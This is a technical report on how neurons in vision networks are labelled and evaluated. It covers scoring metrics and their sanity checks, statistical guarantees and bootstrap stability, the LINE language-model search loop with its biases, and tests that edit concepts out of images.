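The contrast set therefore matters as much as the formula. The label "poodle" has an AUC of 0.99975 against 9,995 assorted pictures, but 0.5 against pictures of other dogs, because those activate the neuron just as much as poodles do. So the sibling concepts in the GPT-4V study can reveal a label that is too narrow, while CoSy's ordinary photographs usually can't.

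### Which scores passed

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in eight settings:

| Network | Units |
|---|---|
| ImageNet vision transformer | 1,400 output units, including broader categories |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 2,048 hidden neurons |
| ResNet-18 for scenes | 365 output neurons |
| ResNet-18 for scenes | 512 hidden neurons |
| Bird classifier trained to detect named features | 112 concept neurons |
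| CLIP with classifiers for the same bird features | 112 classifier outputs |
| GPT-2 small | 500 output neurons, one per common word or word fragment |
| GPT-2 XL | 500 output neurons, one per common word or word fragment |

For the output and bird units, they knew the correct concept in advance. For the hidden neurons, they treated the class or category with the highest IoU as correct, which is a weaker standard because the true concept may not have been among the options.

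They counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling all the scores to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on average across the settings. It also had to pass in simulations of ideal neurons whose concepts ranged from very common to very rare. The table shows the results for real networks, using the names in this report. (What it calls AUC is "inverse AUC" in the original.)

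| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) also passed. Some of the results behind these averages were weak, though. When labels were missing, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of the scene network's output neurons. Only correlation and cosine similarity exceeded 90% in every setting.

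Most of the failures happen because the concepts are rare. In the bird data, every concept appears in at least 5% of the pictures, and AUC fell for every unit when labels were missing. An ImageNet class appears in only 0.1% of the pictures, and AUC fell for only 21% of the ImageNet transformer's output units.

Random deletion only roughly imitates a narrow label, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories. They replaced a broad category with its largest subcategory, or a class with the smallest category that contains it. The percentages changed, some by a lot, but the scores that had passed with random deletions and additions still did well.

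Sampling can also make an otherwise good score fail a sanity check. To save money, some studies calculate the correlation on a small sample, half from the strongest activations and half chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs of each kind, and the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when they added wrong labels. If the concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, the wrong labels cover another 0.1%, and 25 random inputs include a wrongly labeled one only about 2.5% of the time. In the simulation of ideal neurons at that frequency, the score fell in 2.7% of cases. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each input to account for how likely it was to be sampled.

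Both of CoSy's scores, AUC and MAD, failed the missing-labels test, so CoSy might rate "poodle" as highly as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. Replacing them with correlation would penalise the correct label "dog" if the control photographs include dogs, because CoSy counts all control photographs as lacking the concept. AUC and MAD largely avoid this penalty because missing labels hardly affect them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using a second model to find the concept in the control photographs, or combining CoSy with a measure that falls when labels are missing, such as recall on real inputs.

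They also checked which scores ranked correct labels highest for units with known concepts. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for IoU, 0.76 for AUC and 0.70 for MAD. Precision reached 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test. The units were mostly output neurons, and the order might differ for hidden ones. Cosine similarity came second overall, but its result fell from about 0.9 to under 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird classifier's concept neurons, even though this doesn't change what the neurons distinguish.

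### Guarantees for a finite list

A method that uses a good score can still choose the wrong label by chance, because it sees only a sample of inputs. Yan and colleagues limit this risk by treating labelling as supervised learning in reverse, where a label that fits the probing pictures by chance is like a network that has overfitted its training data.

Their first guarantee is that the chosen label is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. It assumes that the list is finite and that the probing inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the researcher cares about. Under these assumptions, the measured similarity for any one label differs from the true similarity by more than r with probability at most δ/|C|, where |C| is the number of labels. These probabilities add up to at most δ over the whole list. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every measurement is within r of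 the true value, which gives the 2r limit.

Because of the second assumption, a guarantee based on ImageNet photographs does not extend to X-rays or to pictures from an image generator. The guarantee also covers only agreement with c, which includes SigLIP's mistakes if SigLIP supplies c.

A score can be easy to estimate without being useful. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in one picture out of a thousand and found that estimates of accuracy stabilized with the fewest pictures, while AUC needed far more pictures than IoU. But accuracy failed both sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. When a concept is rare, nearly every picture lacks it and leaves the neuron inactive, so nearly every label has an accuracy close to 1.

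### Measuring stability

Yan and colleagues also measured how much a label depends on the particular pictures in the probing dataset. They used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset at random, allowing repeats.
2. Run the labelling method on it and record the label.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label appears.

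Each neuron gets a set of labels with frequencies instead of one label. In one test, running CLIP-Dissect this way took only about 30% longer than a single run, because the networks process each picture only once. The table shows how often the most common label appeared, averaged over neurons.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
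| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

Network Dissection was very stable for the transformer but very unstable for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, where it took seven labels on average to cover 90% of the runs. A single run gives only one of those labels, with no sign that a slightly different set of pictures might have produced another.

A stable label can still be wrong. If the candidate list lacks "water", the water neuron may get the label "boat" in all 100 runs, because resampling keeps the same list and the same kinds of pictures.

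To turn the frequencies into a guarantee, Yan and colleagues collect the most common labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. They then calculate a minimum probability that this set contains the right label. The calculation also assumes that the right label is on the list of candidate labels and that its true similarity exceeds every other label's by at least some margin Δ. The first assumption excludes cases where a method needs to find a new concept, such as "vertical rails", which is missing from Broden and which resampling could not have added.

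The calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all use the same dataset, so an unusual dataset could skew the results of all of them in the same way. The paper also gives two contradictory versions of the formula, so it would be unwise to rely on an exact probability calculated from it.

### When any phrase can be a label

Free-form methods have no candidate list, so the first guarantee does not apply to them directly. If the number of possible labels is infinite, the margin r is infinite too. But real labels have a limited length, and r grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, 10,000 probing pictures, accuracy as the score and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows:

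| Labels allowed | Number of labels | Largest shortfall (2r) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 words | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.069 |
| Up to 5 words | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.103 |
| Up to 10 words | 10⁴³ | 0.143 |
| Up to 50 words | 10²¹⁵ | 0.316 |

The limit for ten-word labels is only about three times the limit of 0.046 for a list of 1,000 words. For AUC, when a concept appears in one picture out of a thousand, the limit already guaranteed nothing with 1,000 words.

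The larger problem is that no method can score 10⁴³ phrases, and the 2r limit holds only if the method picks the highest-scoring of all these phrases. A language model proposes only a handful and may miss a much better one. Without a full search, we know only that any phrase's measured similarity is within r of its true similarity. A researcher can therefore trust a label's score to within r, but won't know whether a better label exists.

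Fresh data makes this weaker result much stronger. If the researcher fixes one label and then draws 10,000 new pictures to test it, r falls to about 0.014. The label's length and the number of other labels the language model could have written don't matter, because only one label is tested. If the researcher tests five labels on the new pictures and keeps the best, r is about 0.016. Both values hold only if nobody uses the new pictures to revise the labels.

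The guarantee based on resampling suffers more. With accuracy as the score, its proof limits the chance of choosing the wrong label in a single run to

p ≤ 2|C| × exp(−nΔ²/2)

For 10,000 pictures and a margin Δ of 0.05, this limit is 0.7% with 1,000 labels and 22% with 30,000. With a million labels it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The margin also shrinks as the list grows, because a longer list contains more labels with nearly the same meaning. If "sofa" and "couch" are both on the list, neither can score 0.05 higher than the other. A free-form method can produce endless near-synonyms, so it would make more sense to group labels by meaning before counting them.

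### Classifiers trained without the concept

Even with plenty of new test pictures, a high score can come from a correlated feature. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed this for concept classifiers, which are trained to detect a concept from the activations of a whole layer. Training produces a direction in those activations, called a concept activation vector, that is supposed to represent the concept. Researchers often judge the vector by the classifier's accuracy.

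The experiment used a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each one, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a classifier on 50 pictures with the object, say a horse, and 50 without it.
2. They ran it on other pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses.
3. They trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
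4. They tested both classifiers on the same new pictures, half of them with horses.

The second classifier was trained without any pictures annotated as containing a horse. Yet classifiers trained this way reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard ones and 50% for guessing. The false-positive vectors also pointed in much the same direction as the standard vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

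Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard classifiers rely heavily on correlated features. The accuracy result supports their main point, that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents its concept. The similarity between the vectors is harder to interpret, because they chose the false positives that the first classifier responded to, which made some similarity inevitable. Some of the false positives may also have had real features of the object. If the classifier mistakes cows for horses, the second vector may represent four legs and a long head, which horses also have. A few false positives may even have been horses that Broden's annotators missed.

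They propose judging vectors by other measures, including whether a vector responds where the picture shows the concept. They found that classifiers designed to use this spatial information matched their concepts more closely. The same check would help with the water neuron if it is a convolutional channel. Its grid of activations should be high on the water around a boat and low on the boat itself, so "boat" would have a low IoU even if every picture of water in the dataset also showed a boat.

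## Searching for a better label in a loop: LINE

A score can also guide the search for a label. In LINE, the method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, a language model proposes a label, receives its score and tries again. The search can therefore reach labels outside a fixed vocabulary. But because it keeps the label with the highest score, it also favours labels that score well by luck or because of how the generator draws them.

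### How the loop works

LINE labels one neuron at a time:

1. It scores the 1,000 ImageNet class names and puts ten of them on a scoreboard: the five with the highest scores and five chosen at random.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label of one to three words.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), draws five pictures of the label.
4. The network under study processes the pictures. The neuron's mean activation becomes the label's score, and the label joins the scoreboard.
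5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model writes a summary label based on the three best labels so far, and the method scores it in the same way.
6. The label with the highest score wins.

The language model receives only words and numbers, not pictures, and the prompt gives worked examples of how to reason from them. In one example, "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" all have high scores, and the answer given is "polka dots". The prompt also lists the labels the model has already proposed, which it must not repeat.

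Unlike the GPT-4V study, LINE doesn't use exemplars, so its labels can't be just captions for the most strongly activating pictures in one dataset. The drawback is that the language model has to infer what several objects have in common visually from their names alone.

To vary the pictures, the method adds a random camera angle, such as "aerial view", and random lighting, such as "studio lighting", to each prompt. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that these additions often overshadow abstract labels.

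LINE scores labels by their mean activation because AUC is often close to 1 for many labels, which makes them hard to rank, and because MAD needs a set of control pictures. But for any one neuron, the mean and MAD always rank labels in the same order, because the control pictures are the same for every label. LINE therefore searches for the label with the highest MAD on its own pictures, and CoSy later uses MAD to judge the result.

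### The weightlifting neuron

Zaigrajew and colleagues print a full record of the search for neuron 1255 of a ResNet50 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. The four best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The search then went as follows:

| Round | Proposed label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars (already on the scoreboard) | 0.35 |
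| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell (already on the scoreboard) | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell (already on the scoreboard) | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is not an ImageNet class name, and it scored far higher than any name on the list. An earlier version of the paper labels the same neuron "strength training", which means nearly the same thing, so the search seems to find this concept reliably.

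In three of the remaining rounds, the language model proposed labels that were already on the scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention these repeats as a limitation, along with the model's tendency to stay with the best-scoring topic. Every proposal after the third round was about weights, bars or iron, and none scored close to 1.46.

The summary label scored lower than each of the three labels it was meant to summarise ("weightlifting", "pool table" and "dumbbell"). The language model's explanation for the label was that weightlifting and pool both involve physical activity with a table. Weightlifting doesn't involve a table, but the task required a connection between the two words. The explanation shows where the label came from, but it isn't evidence about the neuron.

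### What became of the pool table

"Pool table" scored higher than "dumbbell" and "barbell", yet the final label is unrelated to pool. The earlier version of the paper calls "pool table" an incorrect label that the search later improved. But the neuron still responds to pool tables, even though the search found a label with a higher score.

That response is unlikely to be a fluke. The fifth-best of the 1,000 class names was "leonberg", a breed of dog, which scored only 0.27. If luck could raise an unrelated label to 0.88, we would expect several other unrelated labels to score above 0.27.

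One explanation is that the neuron is polysemantic and responds separately to weightlifting and to pool tables. Another is that it responds to something pictures of both tend to show. The network learned to recognise places, and gyms and games rooms are both large indoor rooms with equipment on the floor. This would also explain why "weightlifting" scored twice as high as "dumbbell", since a picture of weightlifting is more likely to show a gym. The label "weightlifting" is too narrow under either explanation, but pictures of a weightlifter on a beach and of a gym with the weights removed would help to decide between them. If the neuron responds to the room, only the gym should activate it strongly. If it is polysemantic, the weightlifter on the beach should activate it, and so should a pool table on a lawn.

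Other neurons resemble neuron 1255 in this respect. LINE labelled one neuron of an ImageNet ResNet50 "weimaraner", another breed of dog, with a score of 3.18, and "dial telephone" came second with 2.71. Someone who read only the final label would not learn about the telephones, so Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend that people who audit a network report the whole scoreboard.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried joining the three best labels with "and". For the network that contains neuron 1255, the average simulation score rose from 0.036 to 0.065, suggesting that the second and third labels contain information that the best one lacks. But INVERT's average for the same network also rose, from 0.016 to 0.048, when it used three concepts instead of one, so the gain doesn't depend on how LINE finds labels. They kept the single label as their main result because the joined descriptions can be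 complicated or consist of synonyms.

They also suggest restarting the search and telling both models to ignore the concepts already found. The instruction would have to exclude the whole topic, or the second search might return a related label such as "strength training". *NeuronScope*, a method for neurons in language models, instead starts by separating a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings, then uses the neuron's activations to refine the explanation of each group.

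### How many of the labels are new

Generated labels won for 25% of neurons on average, but the share was as high as 44%.

The share depends heavily on how well the list suits the network. Generated labels won for 76 of 200 neurons (38%) in the two networks trained on Places365, compared with less than 20% in the other four networks. Three of those four were trained on ImageNet, so the list contained the names of the classes they had learned to recognise. A network trained to recognise places is more likely to have neurons for activities and settings, and ImageNet has few names for these.

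Zaigrajew and colleagues also cut the starting list at random to 20% and then 10% of its length, and tested 50 neurons per network. The share of winning labels that the language model had generated rose to as much as 58%. The networks had not changed, so the extra generated labels came from shortening the list. If the cut removes "barbell" and the language model then proposes it, "barbell" counts as a generated label. The generated labels did not fully make up for the missing names. Average AUC fell by at most 0.06 in any network, but in the ImageNet ResNet50 average MAD fell from 5.63 to 3.74 with the shortest list.

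Some generated labels are new only in spelling. For one neuron of the Places365 ResNet18, the top label was "barber's chair", with a score of 2.16, and the second was "barber chair", an ImageNet class, with 2.12. Other labels are real additions to the vocabulary, such as "winter sports" for a neuron in DINOv3, a vision model whose training data is not public. Even so, "winter sports" would be on almost any list of common English phrases. To find out how many labels go beyond the older methods' vocabularies, researchers would have to merge synonyms and spelling variants, then compare the labels with the 20,000 words that CLIP-Dissect uses by default.

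### Higher AUC, almost the same correlation

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured what the language model contributes by comparing LINE with a list-only version, which skips the loop and returns the best ImageNet class name. They scored the labels with CoSy and by simulation with SigLIP.

| Network | AUC, list only | AUC, LINE | Correlation, list only | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, best earlier method |
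|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| All six | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.041 |

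The last two average correlations for LINE and its list-only version are 0.047 and 0.045, which are close to zero. The paper prints them as 0.47 and 0.45, which would be respectable correlations, but the units in the caption are tenths. Another average in the same units is printed as 1.11, which confirms the scaling because no correlation can exceed 1.

Compared with the list-only version, the loop raised AUC in all six networks, but it raised the correlation in only three and lowered it in the other three. Overall, the correlation rose by 0.002. It varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an average over 600 neurons is uncertain by about 0.002, and the rise is not clear evidence of improvement. The loop raised the correlation in both Places365 networks, where the class names suit the network least, but an earlier method still had a higher correlation there.

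Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to their scoring function, which they designed to agree with CoSy. A standard formula shows why a higher mean activation may not raise the correlation. Suppose that a label fits a share ρ of the photographs, and that SigLIP recognises it perfectly. Then

correlation = d × √(ρ(1 − ρ))

where d is the difference between the neuron's mean activation on photographs that fit the label and on the rest, divided by the standard deviation over all photographs. A broad label with d = 2 that fits 1% of the photographs has a correlation of 0.20. A narrow label with d = 4 that fits 0.1% has a correlation of 0.13. LINE would choose the narrow label because its pictures activate the neuron more, although it predicts the neuron's behaviour less well.

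Like AUC and MAD, the mean therefore barely penalises a label that is too narrow. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the highest activations also account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and weaker activations often come from very different inputs. A search that looks only for pictures with high activations tends to miss those inputs.

The formula doesn't fully explain why the correlations are so low. LINE's labels had an average MAD of 3.71 on CoSy's pictures. If real photographs that fit a label raised the activation by as much, and one photograph in a thousand fit it, the correlation would be about 0.12, more than twice the reported average. SigLIP's mistakes probably explain part of the gap. The neurons may also respond more strongly to generated pictures of a concept than to ordinary photographs of it.

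### The luckiest of many averages

The winning label has the highest average of many, and each average comes from only five pictures, so some of its lead will usually be luck.

Suppose ten labels fit a neuron equally well. Each would have a mean activation of 1.0 over an unlimited number of pictures, and the activations for single pictures are normally distributed around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over five pictures then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. The highest of the ten averages will be about 1.34, although every label's true mean is 1.0. With 1,000 equally good labels, the highest would be about 1.72.

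A wrong label can also win by luck. Suppose the right label has a true mean of 1.2 and competes with ten wrong ones that each have a true mean of 1.0. The right label comes first only 29% of the time with five pictures per label, and 87% of the time with 50.

The earlier version of the paper contains a direct measurement of this noise. During the search for another neuron's label, the language model proposed "separation" twice, and it scored 0.39 with the first five pictures and 0.32 with the second five. The current version fixes the generator's random seed, so a label always produces the same pictures, and "dumbbell" scored 0.72 both times for neuron 1255. This makes a search easier to reproduce, but it also hides the noise, because a label whose five pictures happen to raise its score will get the same five every time.

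For neuron 1255, the gap between 1.46 and 0.88 is probably too large to be due to luck. But "barber's chair" and "barber chair" name the same thing, and a lead of 0.04 between two sets of five pictures means very little.

Luck could make the 25% discovery rate too high or too low. Each rewording of a good class name is another chance to beat that name's score by luck, which raises the rate. But the best class name's score is the highest of 1,000 averages, so luck probably inflates it more than the score of a label that competes with ten others, which lowers the rate.

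In an experiment from the earlier version, the search ran for 20 rounds, and the best score kept rising slightly to the end. Zaigrajew and colleagues took this as a sign that the loop was still refining its labels, but luck could also explain the rise. The best score so far can never fall, and it would rise now and then even if the language model proposed equally good labels in every round. To tell refinement from luck, researchers would have to save the leading label after each round and score all of these labels on new pictures.

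### New pictures from another generator

Generating new pictures corrects for chance, but not for the image generator's biases. If SDXL always draws weightlifting in a dim room with a rubber floor, its new pictures will show the same kind of room.

We can add such habits to the example with ten equally good labels. Suppose that the way SDXL draws a label shifts the activation for all of its pictures by the same amount, and that this shift varies between labels with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true mean is still 1.0 for every label. On average, the winner's mean activation will be as follows:

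| Pictures used to score the winning label | Mean activation |
|---|---|
| The five pictures from the search | 1.58 |
| New pictures from the same generator | 1.37 |
| New pictures from a generator with unrelated habits | 1.00 |

New pictures from SDXL, the generator used in the search, remove only about a third of the error, because the search chose the winning label partly for how SDXL draws it. LINE had this advantage on CoSy, which also used SDXL. The table shows how much the scores changed when Zaigrajew and colleagues searched with FLUX.1 instead.

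| Search | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| List only, with SDXL | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Best earlier method | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

LINE did better on CoSy with FLUX than the list-only version did with SDXL, the benchmark's own image generator. The loop's advantage in AUC and MAD therefore does not come only from peculiarities of SDXL's images.

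The choice of generator affects individual labels more than these averages. In a test on 30 neurons in the earlier version, changing the generator changed the winning label 80% of the time. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the alternatives as consistent in meaning, giving "bookshop" and "bookcase" as an example. These are close, but a bookshop is a place and a bookcase is furniture, so a network that recognises places may well treat them differently.

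The prompt can change the result even when the image generator stays the same. LINE labeled one neuron in the Places365 ResNet18 "swim suit". The pictures from its search had a mean activation of 5.52, about twice the level that the neuron exceeds on only 1% of the photographs in the dataset. On CoSy's pictures, also generated by SDXL, the label had an AUC of 0.42, worse than chance. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference. CoSy's prompt specifies a close-up, whereas LINE's random camera angles include wide shots that may show a swimming pool. The neuron may respond to the pool, which a close-up of a swimsuit would leave out.

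Using another generator won't necessarily fix a problem like this, because SDXL and FLUX may both draw swimmers beside pools and boats on water. One prompt has to specify a swimsuit in a shop window, and another has to specify a pool without swimmers.

Larger samples would slow LINE down. It already takes six to nine minutes per neuron on powerful graphics processors, and image generation accounts for 88% of that time. At the reported speed, labeling the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of the Places365 ResNet50 would take almost ten days on one processor. Generating 50 pictures instead of five for every proposal would multiply the image generation time by ten. It would be faster to run the search with five pictures per proposal and then generate 50 new ones for each of the two best labels. A full search generates about 55 pictures for a neuron's proposals, so the extra 100 would roughly triple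 the total.

### Where the search fails

The language model sometimes misses a property that a person might notice at once. For one neuron of the Places365 ResNet18, the two best labels in the search were "cab" (2.58) and "rapeseed" (2.23), while LINE's summary label, about vehicles, scored 0.47. Taxis and rapeseed fields are often yellow, and CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "yellow". On CoSy's pictures, "yellow" had an AUC of 0.84 and "cab" only 0.57.

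A high AUC doesn't rule out the same mistake. LINE labelled a neuron in the ImageNet ResNet50 "peacock", with an AUC of 0.99. The summary step proposed "iridescence", but that scored 0.88 in the search, compared with 3.32 for "peacock". The runner-up in the search was "bottlecap", and CLIP-Dissect's label was "buttons", with an AUC of 0.86. Bottle caps, buttons and the spots on a peacock's tail are all small and round, so "small circles" may be a better description. Pictures of many kinds of small circles, and of peacocks with their tails out of view, would test this.

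An ambiguous word can also cause trouble. Another neuron of the same network got the label "organ" with a score of 3.55, ahead of "gong" with 3.26. On CoSy's pictures, "gong" scored far higher, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.52 for "organ". Chance may have put "organ" ahead in the search, or the generator may have drawn musical instruments for one prompt and body parts for the other.

LINE's search can also fail because of its starting labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on neurons from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that identifies which neurons matter most for a class and whether they detect the object itself or a spurious feature. LINE labeled one neuron linked to the class "bathing cap" as "graduation attire", and the pictures for that label activated the neuron less than those of competing methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the starting labels, which were unrelated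 to whatever the neuron detects, so the language model had no useful scores to work from. DEXTER, a method that adjusts an image generator's prompt to activate a neuron more strongly, gave the label "population". Pictures of graduations and populations both tend to show many people, so the neuron may respond to crowds, but neither label makes this clear.

A longer or more varied starting list might help in such cases, but Zaigrajew and colleagues expect diminishing returns from the extra computation. They also considered taking the starting labels from the neuron's exemplars. This would probably have helped with the bathing-cap neuron, but the labels would then depend on which pictures the dataset contains, a dependence that LINE avoids.

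Specialised images are a more basic obstacle, because the language model must be able to name the concept and the generator must be able to draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that generators for medical and satellite images either don't exist or perform too poorly. If a neuron in an X-ray network detects a particular kind of fracture and the generator draws it badly, the correct label will get a low score, which will steer the language model toward other labels.

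## Removing the concept from the image: LINE and MAIA

Researchers can edit a concept out of a photograph that shows it, instead of generating pictures of the concept. If the neuron responds to the concept, its activation should fall.

### What a pair of pictures cancels out

Pictures with boats differ from pictures without them in many other ways, so comparing the two groups mixes all of these differences together. In an edited pair, only the boat is meant to change.

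Water appears in 95% of boat pictures and 5% of the rest, so the water neuron's average activation differs between the two groups by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which looks like strong support for the label "boat". If we instead erase the boat from each boat picture and leave the water alone, the average change in activation is 0.

More generally, suppose a boat adds b to the activation and the surroundings add s. The average activations of the two groups then differ by b plus the difference in their average s. Within a pair, s is the same in both pictures, so the activations differ by (b + s) − s = b.

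Pairs also give more precise results. If activations in each group have standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages of two separate groups of n pictures has standard deviation σ√(2/n). For n pairs whose activations have correlation r, the standard deviation of the average difference is σ√(2(1 − r)/n). With r = 0.9, ten pairs give as precise a result as two separate groups of 100 pictures.

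These advantages disappear if the edit changes anything else that affects the neuron.

### Erasing volcanoes and steam trains

Zaigrajew and colleagues used edited pairs to check some of the labels that LINE had found for a ResNet50 trained on Places365. They took validation photographs that strongly activated a neuron and gave them to an editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, with an instruction such as "Remove the volcano from the image". Then they compared the neuron's activation before and after the edit.

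Removing a volcano reduced neuron 1564's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for neuron 549. A third neuron's activation fell when the editing model removed or altered a barometer.

These results show more than a high AUC would. The sky above the volcano was still in the edited picture, so the neuron wasn't simply responding to the sky. But the edit also removed a mountain, and a neuron that responds to all mountains would have stopped responding too. To test whether the label should say "volcano" rather than "mountain", one would have to replace the volcano with an ordinary mountain of about the same size. Replacing the steam train with a diesel locomotive would similarly test whether "steam" belongs in the label.

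Zaigrajew and colleagues also show edits that went wrong:

- The object sometimes stayed in the picture. This happened in two photographs for neuron 168 and one for neuron 1099.
- The editing model sometimes changed unrelated parts of the picture, as it did for neuron 489.
- The edited picture sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which may lower the activation by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this when they edited larger numbers of pictures.
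- In one of six photographs for neuron 489, the activation rose after the edit, although they describe the edits for this neuron as largely successful.

If an edit fails to remove the object, a correct label can look wrong. An edit that also changes the image's resolution can make a wrong label look right. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a test failed because of the label or the edit. An apparent success is uncertain too, because a side effect of the edit may have caused it.

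The evidence is a set of examples they inspected by eye. They chose the neurons at random, but apparently only from those strongly associated with their labels, and they don't report how often removal worked across neurons. The volcano and steam train examples therefore support two labels but provide little evidence about the other 2,046 neurons in the layer. To measure a success rate, researchers would have to choose neurons regardless of how well their labels scored, edit the same number of photographs for each, and count the neurons whose activation fell by more than a threshold set in advance.

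### Boats on water and boats on land

Erasing an object also doesn't show whether the neuron needs something else in the scene. The four-picture comparison suggested for the "rug" neuron can show this, and it also lets us calculate the size of each effect. With boats and water, the water neuron responds as follows:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1 | 0 |
| No boat | 1 | 0 |

Adding a boat changes the activation by 1 − 1 = 0 on water and by 0 − 0 = 0 on land, so its average effect is 0. Adding water changes the activation by 1 − 0 = 1 with or without a boat, so its average effect is 1, and the correct label is "water" rather than "boat".

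Now suppose that a neuron fires only for boats on water. It returns 1 for the picture with both and 0 for the other three. A boat raises the response by 1 on water and by 0 on land, so its average effect is 0.5. The average effect of water is also 0.5. Neither single-word label is right, because "boat" wrongly predicts a response to a boat on a trailer and "water" wrongly predicts a response to an empty lake.

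A single removal test would miss that the activation depends on both the boat and the water. Erasing the boat from the lake takes the activation from 1 to 0, which seems to confirm the label "boat". Replacing the lake with a field but keeping the boat has the same effect, which seems to confirm "water". A researcher who tried only one of these edits would have a wrong label and apparent causal evidence for it.

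Removal can also lead us to reject a label that is partly right. If a neuron fires for either boats or water, erasing a boat from the water changes nothing, because the water still activates the neuron. The label "boat" is still partly right, because a boat on a trailer with no water in view would also activate the neuron.

The four-picture design distinguishes all these neurons. In the table, the interaction is the effect of a boat on water minus its effect on land.

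| What the neuron responds to | Boat on water | Boat on land | Water alone | Neither | Average effect of boat | Average effect of water | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only boats on water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Boats or water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last two neurons have the same average effects, so researchers should report all four activations and not just the averages.

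Real activations are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and an interaction can arise because a network cuts off low values. Suppose a boat and water each add 0.6, and the neuron subtracts 1 from the total and returns 0 if the result is negative. It returns 0.2 for a boat on water and 0 for the other three pictures. "Boat on water" fits all four results, but a picture filled with water might add 1.2 and activate the neuron without a boat, so the test should vary the amount of water too.

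### Controls for the edit

Even four carefully planned pictures can give misleading results if the editing itself changes the activation. Four controls would catch most of the problems that Zaigrajew and colleagues ran into.

One control is to erase an unrelated object of similar size. If a picture shows a boat beside a jetty, one can erase the jetty and keep the boat. If the activation falls as much as it does when the boat is erased instead, the fall is not evidence of a response to boats in particular.

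The editing model replaces the boat with open water and then paints a similar boat in the same place. If the neuron responds to boats, its activation should return almost to the original level, and any shortfall estimates how much the editing lowered it. For example, if the activation is 10 in the original, 5 without the boat and 8 with the boat restored, the editing accounts for about 2 of the 5 points lost. The shortfall also includes any effect of a change in resolution, provided that the two edited pictures are the same size.

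The restored picture is particularly useful when the test starts with a neuron's exemplars. Researchers choose exemplars for their extreme activations, which may depend partly on small details such as a reflection or the exact angle of a mast. Redrawing those details tends to lower the activation even if the concept stays in the picture.

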